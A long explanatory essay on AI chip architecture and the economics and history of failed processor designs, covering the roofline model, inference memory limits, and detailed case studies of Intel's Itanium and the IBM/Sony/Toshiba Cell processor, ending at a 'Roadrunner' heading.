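# Why promising chip architectures fail, and what that means for forecasts of AI compute

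## What makes a chip architecture useful for AI

A chip architecture is the way a processor organises its arithmetic units, memory and control circuits, together with the demands this places on software. Companies have put large sums into new architectures for decades, and many promising designs disappeared. Intel's Itanium, the Cell processor from IBM, Sony and Toshiba, and Intel's Xeon Phi all had wealthy backers, but their makers eventually dropped them. Most artificial intelligence (AI) work came to run on two other designs: the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others first sold for drawing images, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for neural networks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the computing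 capacity in use, and Google shipped the second-largest volume.

### From program to instructions

A processor carries out instructions, which are small commands to fetch a number from memory, multiply two numbers, or store a result. Programmers usually write in a language such as Python or C++, and a program called a compiler translates their code into instructions for a particular kind of chip. The compiler also sets the order of the instructions, selects which intermediate results stay close to the arithmetic units, and tries to find operations that the chip can do at the same time. Some architectures include circuits that reorder the work while the program runs. Others depend on the compiler to set the order in advance, so a weak compiler makes them slow no matter how many arithmetic units they have.

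Neural networks make this easier than most software does, because their work is so regular. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying grids of these numbers (matrices) by grids of data. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as basically a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, with a stack of fast memory attached. GPUs have also become more specialised for this work, though they still run many other kinds of program. Only two of the 66 processing clusters in NVIDIA's H100 can draw graphics (NVIDIA, 2022). Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* explains that XLA, Google's compiler for AI chips, analyses a whole program at once and fuses separate operations into one. The chip can then pass a result straight to the next operation without going through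 main memory.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

An H100 has 50 megabytes of shared cache on the processor, made of a fast and costly kind of memory called SRAM. It also has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor. A model with billions of parameters fits only in the HBM, so the processor has to read the parameters from there, which is slow, before it can compute with them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between the HBM and the processor.

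According to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. These figures are for an old manufacturing process and ordinary memory, so the exact ratio on a current AI chip will differ.

Moving data can also take far longer than computing on it. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives the example of adding two lists of a billion 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's B200. At the chip's peak speed, the maximum number of operations it could do per second, the billion additions take 0.44 microseconds. Moving the six billion bytes involved takes 0.75 milliseconds, about 1,700 times as long. (The guide prints 0.44 and 75 milliseconds, which don't follow from its own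 inputs.) The 0.44 microseconds somewhat understates the time the additions need, because the peak speed is for units that only multiply matrices. Lockwood's *Peak FLOPS* lists the H100's general-purpose units at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second and its matrix units at 989 trillion 16-bit ones. But even if the additions ran fifteen times slower, moving the data would take over a hundred times as long.

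According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The arithmetic figure is for 64-bit operations, which AI hardly uses, but 16-bit speed has also mostly grown faster than bandwidth in recent chips.

### The roofline formula

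A simple formula captures the trade-off. Suppose a program performs some number of operations and moves some number of bytes. The arithmetic takes the operations divided by the chip's peak speed, and the transfers take the bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. Modern chips overlap the two, so the total time is roughly whichever is longer. Dividing the operations by that time gives:

achievable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

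The model is called "roofline" because, on a graph of speed against operations per byte, the limit climbs in a straight line and then goes flat at the peak speed. According to Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts*, Samuel Williams, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, could not yet get hold of IBM's Cell, one of the failed chips, so he built the model's forerunner to estimate how fast the chip would run scientific programs.

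For example, NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H100 chip. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that the chip can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. Lockwood calculates this lower figure from the hardware, which has 528 matrix units that each do 1,024 operations per clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks per second. The chip's memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program must do about 295 operations (989 / 3.35) for every byte it moves, or some of the arithmetic units will sit idle.

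Few kinds of computation perform that many operations per byte. By imec's count, multiplying a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by a single column of numbers takes one operation per byte, which caps an H100 at 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of its peak. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes 1,365 operations per byte, well above the threshold, because each byte is reused more. Doubling the width of two square matrices quadruples the data but multiplies the arithmetic by eight, so each byte is used in twice as many operations.

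The roofline is an upper limit on performance, and how close a program gets to it depends on the software. Patel and Singh give the example of FlashAttention, which computes attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to what came before. On the A100, the GPU that preceded the H100, the original version reached 25 to 40% of the chip's peak speed, and its successor reached 50 to 73%.

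### Training and inference

Training fits a model's parameters to data, and inference runs the finished model. Both consist of the same matrix arithmetic, but they place very different loads on a chip.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In 16-bit matrix multiplications, the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens the chip handles together, as long as that number is small compared with the dimensions of the matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a training job with 16,000 tokens on each GPU. That is far more than it takes for arithmetic to become the limit, so training runs fairly close to the advertised speed, at about 80 to 85% of peak for matrix work on an H100 and nearer 95% on a TPU. Training has its own bottleneck in the links between chips,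 where the same formula applies. In the textbook's example, two TPUs split one multiplication over a link of 45 billion bytes per second, and the link limits speed unless the shared dimension of the matrices exceeds 8,755.

Inference has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which resembles training. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, going through all the parameters again for each new token.

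Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the time per token as the longer of the time to read every parameter from memory and the time to do one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each request. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, on a single H100 serving one user, reading the parameters takes 20.9 milliseconds and the 140 billion operations take 0.14 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most 48 tokens per second, using 0.7% of its peak arithmetic rate. The roofline gives the same result, since two operations per byte times 3.35 trillion bytes per second is 6.7 trillion operations per second.

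Batching, or serving many requests together, greatly improves this because one pass through the parameters serves every request. Erdil's formula gives a break-even point of about 148 requests for this example. Up to that batch size, each user still gets 48 tokens per second, while the chip's total output rises from 48 to about 7,000 tokens per second.

Actual servers fall short of that because they also have to store a KV cache, which Erdil's simple case leaves out. The cache holds intermediate results for each conversation, and the chip rereads them at every token. Patel and Singh calculate that a conversation with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache after about 4,000 tokens. Our 70-gigabyte model leaves only 10 gigabytes free on the H100, enough for seven such conversations, which would bring the chip to about 4% of its peak. Operators spread large models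 over several chips partly to get more memory.

Smaller models leave room for large batches, but memory still limits their speed. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (*Mind the Memory Gap*, 2025) ran a model with 2.7 billion parameters on an H100. It produced 225 tokens per second with one request at a time and 7,607 with 256, or about 34 times as many tokens for 256 times as many requests. In all the models they tested, the attention step spent over half its cycles waiting for data. These were older models that cache a lot of data per token. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 8B caches about a quarter as much per token as Llama 2 7B, so the measured slowdown probably overstates the problem for newer models of that size at the same length of text. But conversations have also grown longer, which makes the cache larger.

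All this matters more as usage grows. Erdil estimates that cumulative spending on inference is comparable to the cost of training, and in some cases higher. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference. By August, Patel and Singh had reported that Google's next TPU generation would have separate chips for training and inference.

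### Precision and chip generations

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Fewer bits mean a coarser approximation, but neural networks still work surprisingly well with it. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the arithmetic speed, according to NVIDIA. These effects cancel in the roofline, so the batch size needed to keep a chip busy hardly changes. Storing parameters at 8 bits while calculating at 16, as in the example above, halves that batch size.

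Precision also complicates comparisons between chip generations. NVIDIA advertised the H100 as about six times faster than the A100. That figure is the product of 22% more processing cores, a doubling of speed within each core, a clock about 1.3 times faster, and another doubling from the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 is 3.2 times faster. Epoch AI judges that lowering precision has little more speed to offer, since common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

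The four Nvidia chips below show how unevenly the company's chips improve from one generation to the next. The peak and bandwidth figures come from Patel and Singh and from Nvidia, and do not assume sparsity. The last two columns apply the formulas above.

| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Operations per byte needed for peak | Ceiling for one user, 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (tokens/s) |
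|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 29 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 48 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 69 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 114 |

Peak arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while the maximum speed for a single user rose fourfold. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but its larger, faster memory raises the maximum speed for a single user by 43%.

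### The fixed cost of a design

Each generation takes a lot of time and money before anyone sells a chip. Engineers design for a particular manufacturing process, simulate and check the circuits, and then have a factory make the photomasks, the stencils that print the design onto silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and reports gaps of 27, 15 and 15 months between the first four TPU generations. OpenAI has since moved faster, taking its Jalapeño inference chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, with its own AI models doing part of the work. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* reports that manufacturing after tape-out takes about another six months and costs tens of millions of dollars,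 and that the company may have to repeat this step if the chip does not work.

Industry experts told Reuters that designing one version of an AI chip could cost as much as $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware might double that, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*. If a company spreads $1 billion over 20,000 chips, each carries $50,000 of development cost, more than the $34,000 that Epoch AI gives as the release price of an H100. Over 1.5 to 2 million chips, IAPS's estimate of Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024, the cost per chip falls to between $500 and $670. A newcomer with a better design can therefore fail just because it sells too few chips. It also has to keep up with improvements in performance per dollar, which has doubled about every two and a half years.

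High sales volume also improves a chip's software, because programmers tune their code for chips that many people already own. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming system for its GPUs, has benefited from years of this work. Patel and Singh cite an independent test of AMD's MI300X, a GPU with a higher advertised peak than the H100. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against an advertised 1,307 trillion, and was slower than the H100. They attribute this to AMD's immature software.

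### Counting compute

Forecasters and governments mostly measure AI hardware by its peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI adds up the world's chips in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's peak 8-bit speed into a number of H100s. US export controls use total processing performance, which is peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Some laws also impose duties once a model's training passes a set number of operations. These units are sensible for training on GPUs and TPUs, which run near their peak speeds during training. They are less reliable for inference, where an H200 counts the same as an H100 despite its larger, faster memory. The units suit chips that do dense, low-precision matrix arithmetic and use high-bandwidth memory, but such chips have dominated for only part of the history of computing. How should forecasts of AI compute, and rules written around chips, allow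 for the chance that different hardware becomes important?

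## Itanium, 1989 to 2021: leaving the scheduling to the compiler

Itanium was a family of server processors that Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) developed together from 1994. Unlike its fastest rivals, Itanium left most of the ordering of instructions to the compiler. In 2000 the market-research firm IDC forecast that customers would spend $28 billion on Itanium servers in 2004, but they spent about $1.4 billion.

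### Two ways to find parallel instructions

By the early 1990s a fast processor could start several instructions in each clock cycle, provided they did not depend on one another. In the sequence a = b + c, d = a × 2, e = f + g, the multiplication has to wait for the first addition, but the second addition can start at the same time as the first. Computer architects call this overlap instruction-level parallelism.

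An out-of-order processor works out, while the program runs, which instructions can overlap. It reads ahead, holds the upcoming instructions in a buffer (the reorder window), and starts any instruction whose inputs are ready. It then records the results in the original order, so the program behaves as if the instructions had run in that order. The circuits for this take up space and use power, and they grow quickly as the chip starts more instructions at once, because it has to check every pair for a dependence. That is one pair for two instructions, six pairs for four, and 15 for six.

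Alternatively, the compiler can find the overlap before the program runs. In a very long instruction word (VLIW) machine, the compiler packs independent operations into one wide instruction, and the chip runs them together without checking for conflicts. Two companies tried to sell such computers in the 1980s. According to SIGARCH's *Brief and Biased History of Computer Architecture*, Josh Fisher's Multiflow shipped over 100 machines before it failed, and Cydrome, where Bob Rau was chief architect, went bankrupt in 1988. HP began its own research in 1989 and hired both men. Code for a classic VLIW machine is tied to the timing of one model, so every program needs a new version for a wider successor. In HP's design, the compiler marked only which instructions were independent, and each chip could run as many of them at once as it had room for. HP and Intel later named this approach explicitly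 parallel instruction computing (EPIC).

### Bundles, predicates and early loads

Itanium instructions come in bundles of three, each with a template, a short code that identifies the types of instruction inside and the position of any "stop". The compiler guarantees that the instructions between two stops do not depend on one another, with a few exceptions, such as a branch and the comparison that decides it. According to *Merced Shows Innovative Design* (Gwennap, 1999), the first chip, code-named Merced, took in two bundles, or six instructions, per cycle and sent them straight to its arithmetic, memory and branch units. When it reached a stop, it held back the remaining instructions until the next cycle.

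Branches make this packing harder. A branch is a point where the next instruction depends on a test, and the processor guesses the outcome to avoid waiting for it. Merced lost nine cycles on each wrong guess, enough time to start 54 instructions. Itanium could avoid some branches through predication, in which the compiler includes the instructions from both sides of the test and ties each to a one-bit register called a predicate. The chip then discards the results of any instruction whose predicate is false.

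Loads, which copy a number from memory into a register, are slow, so a compiler tries to start them early. But moving a load ahead of the test that guards it can crash the program, because the address may be invalid. Itanium's speculative load instead records the error in an extra bit on the register, and a later check instruction jumps to repair code if that bit is set. An "advanced load" lets the compiler move a load ahead of a store that might write to the same address. Merced kept a table of up to 32 such loads and compared each later store against it.

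Suppose a program sets x to one more than the number at memory address p if a is greater than b, and to zero otherwise. The compiler might produce this (simplified) code:

```
       ld8.s   r20 = [r12]            // start loading the number at p
       ...                            // several cycles of other work
       cmp.gt  p1, p2 = r10, r11 ;;   // p1 = (a > b), p2 = the opposite
(p1)   chk.s   r20, repair            // did the early load fail?
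(p1)   add     r21 = 1, r20           // x = number + 1
(p2)   mov     r21 = 0 ;;             // x = 0
```

The double semicolons are stops. The last three instructions can run in the same cycle, and the processor doesn't have to predict whether a is greater than b.

### When a load misses the cache

It is hard for the compiler to decide how much other work to put in the line of dots, because the right amount depends on where the number is stored. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast caches. A load from the nearest cache takes a cycle or two, but one from main memory took 100 cycles or more in Itanium's day. The number for the same load can be in the cache on one pass and not on the next, depending on data that the compiler doesn't have.

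If the compiler assumes a hit, it leaves a gap of two cycles between the load and the add. After a miss, Merced keeps going until the add tries to read r20. Then its pipeline stalls, and everything behind the add has to wait, including instructions that have nothing to do with the load. During a 100-cycle stall, a six-wide chip could have started up to 600 instructions. If the compiler assumes a miss, it needs hundreds of unrelated instructions to fill the gap, and ordinary programs rarely have them.

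An out-of-order chip can set aside an add that is waiting for a load and work on other instructions in its window. If the load takes ten cycles, a window of 40 instructions can hide most of the delay, but if it takes 100, the window fills up and the chip stalls as an in-order chip would. Out-of-order execution therefore helps most with medium-length delays.

People who worked with these chips disagree about how much cache misses mattered. In a comment on *EPIC failure* (CChittleborough, 2023), a thread on the Linux news site LWN, anton points out that Itanium's designers chose small, fast first-level caches over larger ones that would have missed less often. Anton infers that compilers had more trouble covering the delays than predicting them. Anton considers branches the bigger problem, because hardware that observes a running program predicts them far more accurately than a compiler can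 in advance. On either account, the compiler lacked information available only when the program runs.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth said that "the wished-for compilers were basically impossible to write", as quoted in *Failures, near-misses, and persistent oversights*, a set of Brown University lecture slides. John Dallman spent 1999 to 2003 moving a commercial mathematical program to Itanium. He says in the LWN thread that Intel never had a real plan for finding the parallelism in ordinary programs, and hoped that many developers would discover enough rules of thumb.

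### Why the bet looked reasonable in 1994

In an internal HP contest in 1993, a simulated EPIC processor was more than twice as fast as a simulated conventional one. HP also believed a single computer company could no longer afford to develop its own processors, so it approached Intel that November. Intel was looking for a 64-bit successor to x86, the instruction set of its PC chips, because 32-bit programs could directly address only four gigabytes of memory. Intel later said that four of its design teams had studied a 64-bit x86 and found it uneconomic. The two companies announced their partnership in June 1994.

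Out-of-order execution was still unproven on x86. Intel's first such chip, the Pentium Pro, was in development, with a window of around 40 instructions. A commenter called farnz, in the same LWN thread, recalls that engineers had good reason to doubt that the window could grow much further. Hand-written EPIC code also contained more parallelism than the Pentium Pro could find in compiled code, but the comparison was unfair because experts had written the EPIC code and a 1994 compiler had produced the other. Farnz argues that better compilers would have helped both designs. Anton disagrees, because the new techniques needed many registers and 32-bit x86 had only eight general registers, against Itanium's 128.

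The Pentium Pro, released in 1995, was much faster than people outside Intel had expected. It held the record on a standard benchmark of integer programs for two months, according to SIGARCH. By 2000 the Pentium 4 had a window of about 128 instructions. Farnz thinks Intel could have seen by 1996 that at least one of its assumptions was wrong, but by then the company had been promoting the new architecture for two years.

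### Delays, the launch and 64-bit x86

Intel planned to finish Merced in 1998. *Merced Slips to Mid-2000* (Gwennap, 1998) reports that by 1996 the design had grown too complex for the intended manufacturing process, so Intel decided to wait for the next one. In a press release, Intel (1997) promised production in 1999 and said the chip would run all existing 32-bit Intel software. In 1998 it moved the date to mid-2000. Gwennap estimated that competing chips became about 25% faster every six months, so a chip that might have been the fastest in 1999 would only match its competitors a year later.

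Itanium finally launched in May 2001, running at up to 800 megahertz when the Pentium 4 ran at 1,700. *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* (Markoff and Lohr, 2002) reported an estimated cost of $5 billion and a first version slower than Intel's 32-bit Pentium chips. Itanium 2 followed in July 2002, with caches that responded about twice as fast.

Existing x86 programs ran slowly on Itanium. Merced had a separate unit to translate their instructions, but a 2001 review quoted in the Brown slides found that older, cheaper processors at the same clock speed ran office software faster. Intel later replaced the hardware translation with software. The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* (2004) reported that Intel expected x86 programs to then run at 50 to 70% of the speed of programs compiled for Itanium. Customers needed new versions of their programs to get full speed, but software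 companies had little reason to write them for so few machines.

Intel's smaller rival AMD extended x86 to 64 bits instead. Its 2003 Opteron ran old 32-bit programs at full speed, and AMD said the extension took only 2 to 3% more silicon. Intel had been secretly working on a similar extension, and in 2004 it put AMD's version into its Xeon server chips. By 2005 Dell and IBM had stopped selling Itanium servers.

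Payments from HP kept Itanium in production. Court documents unsealed in 2012 showed that HP had agreed in 2008 to pay Intel about $440 million to keep making and improving the chips until 2014, and in 2010 to pay a further $250 million to continue until 2017. The last generation, released in 2017, was the 2012 design with a slightly faster clock on some models. Intel made its final shipments in July 2021.

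### Scientific loops, and the case that delays and price were to blame

Itanium was good at regular loops, such as one that multiplies each number in a long list by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in another list. The branch at the end of such a loop nearly always goes the same way and the addresses advance by a fixed step, so the compiler can start loads many passes ahead. It can also overlap the passes, so that the chip loads numbers for the fifth pass while it does arithmetic for the third and stores the results of the first. Itanium's hardware renumbered some registers at each pass to keep the overlapping passes from overwriting each other's values, an idea that came from Cydrome. By Gwennap's account, Merced could load four 64-bit numbers and do four 64-bit operations per cycle, with two instruction slots left over.

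This made Itanium popular for a while in scientific computing, and Silicon Graphics (SGI) sold machines with up to 2,048 of the chips. But from the mid-1990s ordinary processors also gained SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once and handle regular loops with less hardware. Anton argues that Itanium lost to SIMD on loops and to out-of-order execution on everything else. VLIW did last in signal processors, which run small, regular programs. The Qualcomm Hexagon units in many phones are an example.

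Intel and its partners blamed Itanium's slow sales mainly on delays and price. In an article reproduced in Slashdot's *Why Doesn't the Itanium Get the Respect It's Due?*, an Intel manager predicted that Itanium's speed would win customers once Intel removed its price premium by 2007. This explanation has some support. Gwennap estimated that Merced would have beaten every rival on scientific code if it had shipped in 1999, and De Gelas (2005) judged in *Itanium* that Itanium 2 was clearly faster than Sun's competing server chips.

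But the delays came partly from the design. EPIC was supposed to make chips simpler and let them run at higher clock speeds, but Merced became too large for its manufacturing process, needed three cycles to prepare and read its registers where the Pentium III needed two, and ran at less than half the Pentium 4's clock speed. EPIC programs also take up more memory, so the chips needed large, expensive caches. A critic quoted in InternetNews' *Intel bullish on Itanium's growth prospects* suspected that most of Itanium's speed gains came from the cache, and that rival chips with as much cache would have done equally well. Delays also don't explain why the much-improved Itanium 2, which reached the market before Opteron, sold so slowly in 2003. Incompatibility with existing software seems the better explanation, and it would have hurt sales even if Itanium had arrived on time.

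### Forecasts and sales

Early forecasters assumed that Itanium would replace most other server chips. ARN's *IA-64 to overtake RISC*, a pre-launch article, reported IDC's view that Itanium would account for over a fifth of all servers shipped in 2002, while RISC designs, the type that Sun, IBM and HP then sold, would fall below a tenth. In 2000, IDC forecast Itanium server sales of $28 billion for 2004. A contributor to Khan's *The great leveling*, an online discussion from 2004, put that year's total server spending at about $50 billion, so IDC's forecast amounted to more than half the market.

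Itanium sales started close to zero and then grew quickly. Manufacturers sold fewer than 500 Itanium servers in the third quarter of 2001, the first full quarter on the market, according to IDC figures in NT Compatible's *Itanium sales off to a slow start*. Computable's *Verkoop Itanium servers ver beneden peil* (2005) reported sales of 18,730 servers in 2003 and 33,623 in 2004, when revenue tripled. In 2007, manufacturers sold about 55,000 Itanium servers, compared with 8.4 million x86 servers.

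IDC lowered its forecasts as the sales figures came in. *Customer Perceptions of the Future of Itanium* (Bailey, Del Prete and colleagues, 2006) gives IDC's forecast for 2009. The outcomes for 2007 and 2009 below are rough estimates from HP's sales, assuming HP had 95% of the market, as it did in 2008.

| Sales year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5–10% of Intel's revenue, or over $1 billion (Gwennap, 1998) | Servers worth $13.7 million in the third quarter |
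| 2002 | 22.2% of all servers (IDC, before the launch) | Still only about 0.6% in 2007 |
| 2003 | 25,000 servers (IDC, early 2003) | 18,730 servers, worth $479 million |
| 2004 | $28 billion (IDC, 2000) | $1.4 billion |
| 2007 | $8.7 billion, then $7.5 billion (IDC, late 2003) | About $4.6 billion a year by the end of 2008 |
| 2009 | $6.6 billion (IDC, 2005) | About $3.7 billion a year by the end of 2009 |

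The 2003 figure comes from an Intel spokesman who cited IDC, as The Register's *IDC forecasts 2003 will be a good/bad year for Itanium* (2003) pointed out. IDC's own press release a few months earlier had predicted a poor year for the chip. The 2007 figure is also uncertain. The Register took the $7.5 billion as sales for that year alone, but Network Computing described it as the total through 2007, which would be a far more modest forecast.

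IDC's forecast of Itanium sales for 2004 was 20 times too high. Five years later it had several years of sales data, but its forecast for 2009 was still nearly twice the outcome. It had also surveyed 501 American server buyers, more than a third of whom said they were very likely to buy an Itanium server within 18 months. But 307 of the 501 were already HP customers, and HP was replacing its own processors with Itanium, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

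Some forecasts were more cautious. Tech Monitor reported that at a round table before the launch, Microsoft, HP and the analyst firm Gartner suggested that Itanium would not be commonplace until 2003. By 2002, market researchers expected it to have less than 10% of the server market as late as 2007, according to Markoff and Lohr. The first forecast was still too optimistic, because Itanium was rare in 2003, but the second proved right.

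The expectation that Itanium would win also led Compaq to drop its Alpha processor, which Gwennap had expected to be the fastest chip of 1999, and SGI to drop its MIPS line, both in favour of Itanium. Much of Itanium's later revenue came from customers of HP, Compaq and SGI whose old processors had been discontinued.

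## Cell, 2000 to 2012: fast cores with hand-managed memory

Cell was a processor that Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed for Sony's PlayStation 3 games console. The companies opened a joint design centre in Texas in March 2001. More than 400 engineers worked on the chip, and Sony put the budget at about $400 million. The console went on sale in November 2006, and by mid-2008 a version of the chip powered the world's fastest supercomputer.

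Itanium's compilers had to schedule instructions without knowing whether the data for a load would be in the cache. Cell's designers removed that uncertainty by giving eight of the chip's nine cores no cache. Every load on those cores took the same short time, but programmers had to write the code that brought the data onto the chip.

### One general core and eight simple ones

The ninth core, the Power Processing Element (PPE), was a fairly ordinary processor with caches. It ran the operating system and handed out work to the other eight, the Synergistic Processing Elements (SPEs), which did most of the arithmetic. An SPE started instructions in program order and had no hardware for predicting branches. It had 128 registers, each wide enough for four 32-bit numbers. One instruction could multiply four pairs of numbers and add the products to four others, which counts as eight operations.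 At one such instruction per clock cycle and 3.2 billion cycles per second, each SPE peaked at 25.6 billion operations per second, and the eight together at 204.8 billion.

Instead of a cache, each SPE had 256 kilobytes of SRAM, called the local store, which held both its program and its data. An SPE's load and store instructions could access only this memory. To get anything from main memory, the program issued a direct memory access (DMA) command, and a separate circuit copied the block of data while the SPE went on computing. Based on the figures in *Correlating Radio Astronomy Signals with Many-Core Hardware* (2017), the eight local stores could together deliver about 380 billion bytes per second, roughly 15 times as much as main memory.

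### Multiplying two large matrices

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two matrices, A and B, that are 4,096 numbers on a side, and store the result in C. At 32 bits per number, each matrix is 256 times the size of a local store, so the program has to process them in pieces.

The programmer first cuts each matrix into square tiles, typically 64 numbers on a side and 16 kilobytes in size. A tile of C is the sum of 64 products, each of one tile of A and one tile of B. SPEs can compute different tiles of C without waiting for one another.

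The roofline formula shows why the tiles can't be much smaller. Cell has a peak of 204.8 billion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 25.6 billion bytes per second, so a program needs eight operations per byte to keep the SPEs busy. Multiplying two tiles that are n numbers wide takes 2n³ operations. If the SPE keeps the tile of C in its local store and fetches only the tiles of A and B, it moves 8n² bytes, or n/4 operations per byte. Tiles of 64 give 16 operations per byte, but tiles of 32 give exactly eight, with no margin for delays. *Scientific Computing Kernels on the Cell Processor* (Williams, Shalf and colleagues, 2008) found in simulations that tiles of 32 were too small. The largest tiles that fitted in the local store were 96 wide.

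The next step is to transfer the tiles. Programs usually store a matrix row by row or column by column, which scatters each tile over 64 separate strips of memory. The programmer can either issue a list of 64 small copies for each tile or rearrange the whole matrix beforehand so that a single copy fetches each tile.

An SPE's share of the memory bandwidth is one byte per clock tick, so fetching two tiles takes about 33,000 ticks. Multiplying them takes at least 65,536. An SPE that waited for each transfer before starting the arithmetic would reach only two-thirds of its peak speed. To avoid this, the programmer sets aside a second pair of buffers and fetches the next tiles during the current multiplication:

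```
fetch the first tiles of A and B into buffer pair 1, and wait
repeat for each pair of tiles:
    start fetching the next tiles into the other buffer pair
    C = C + A × B, using the tiles that have already arrived
    wait for the transfer to finish, if it hasn't yet
    swap the two buffer pairs
copy the finished tile of C back to main memory
```

Matrix C also needs spare buffers. Alvaro, Kurzak and Dongarra, in *Implementing Matrix Multiplication on the Cell B. E*, estimate that an efficient program needs six to eight buffers, which take up to half the local store. The program's instructions, libraries and stack (the working memory for function calls) had to share the rest, and nothing stopped the stack from growing into the data.

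The last job is the multiplication. An SPE could start two instructions per tick, but only if one did arithmetic and the other did something like a load, a store or a branch. To reach peak speed, it had to start a multiply-add on every tick. Alvaro and colleagues copied one number from A into all four positions of a register, multiplied it by four neighbouring numbers from B, and added the results to four numbers of C. They wrote out 512 of these multiply-adds in a row and repeated the block 128 times. Ordinary address calculations would have taken instruction slots from the arithmetic, so they worked out the addresses in advance and stored them in a table. Lacking better tools, they wrote the code in a spreadsheet, with one column for each kind of instruction. The code ran at 99.8% of an SPE's peak speed.

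That figure covers only arithmetic within the local store, but complete programs came close to it. A program that Daniel Hackenberg published in 2007, described in TU Dresden's *Fast Matrix Multiplication on Cell (SMP) Systems*, reached 202 billion operations per second on one chip, about 99% of its peak. IBM's sample code reached 190 billion.

### Achieved speed on scientific programs

Dense matrix multiplication suits Cell better than almost anything else. Williams and colleagues also tested computations that reuse their data less. The table compares Cell's speeds with those of AMD's Opteron and Intel's Itanium 2, in billions of operations per second. The Fourier transform figure for Cell comes from their performance model, and the others are measurements.

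| Computation | Cell | Share of Cell's peak | Opteron | Itanium 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix multiplication, 32-bit | 201 | 98% | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Heat flow on a 3D grid, 32-bit | 65 | 32% | 1.07 | 1.97 |
| Heat flow on a 3D grid, 64-bit | 7.2 | 49% | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Sparse matrix times a vector, 64-bit | 2.7 | 18% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2D Fourier transform, 32-bit | 40.5 | 20% | 0.34 | 0.15 |

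The comparison somewhat favors Cell. The Opteron dated from 2004 and the Itanium 2 from 2003, and both had a single core. In the 32-bit heat test, Cell also computed four time steps per pass through the data, which the other two chips did not. Without this, the model's estimate for Cell is about 21 billion. But Cell's lead is too large for these differences to explain.

Cell could do at most 14.6 billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which most scientific work needs. That was a fourteenth of its 32-bit peak. Games rarely use 64-bit numbers, so the designers gave little chip area to the circuits for them, and an SPE could start a 64-bit arithmetic instruction only once every seven clock cycles.

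The hardest test was multiplying a sparse matrix, which is mostly zeros, by a vector. The program uses each nonzero number for only two operations, and each number needs a matching element of the vector that could be anywhere in memory. Cell's memory chips delivered at least 128 bytes at a time, so a program that fetched each element separately would have moved about 140 bytes for every two operations and run at no more than 0.35 billion operations per second. Williams and colleagues got over seven times that speed by cutting the matrix into pieces so that the matching parts of the vector fitted in the local store. Their program reached 18% of Cell's peak speed, compared with 8% for the Opteron and 6% for the Itanium 2.

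These results took a lot of work. The group's first Cell program, for sparse matrices, was 600 lines long and took about a month, including the time to learn the chip. Two versions of the grid computation took a week and about 250 lines each, compared with 15 lines for a simple version on an ordinary processor. By then the group had experience, and a complete rewrite for 32-bit numbers took one day.

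Programmers could not avoid the effort by speeding up one routine at a time. *Performance of a Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics Kernel on the Cell Processor* (2008) explains that an existing physics program could not perform well by calling a fast Cell version of each step, because main memory was far too slow to supply the SPEs with data. The programmer had to reorganise the whole calculation. IBM later released compilers that could make the local store behave like an ordinary cache, but *The CBE Hardware Accelerator for Numerical Relativity* (2009) says that programs written this way would not reach the chip's full speed.

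### Roadrunner

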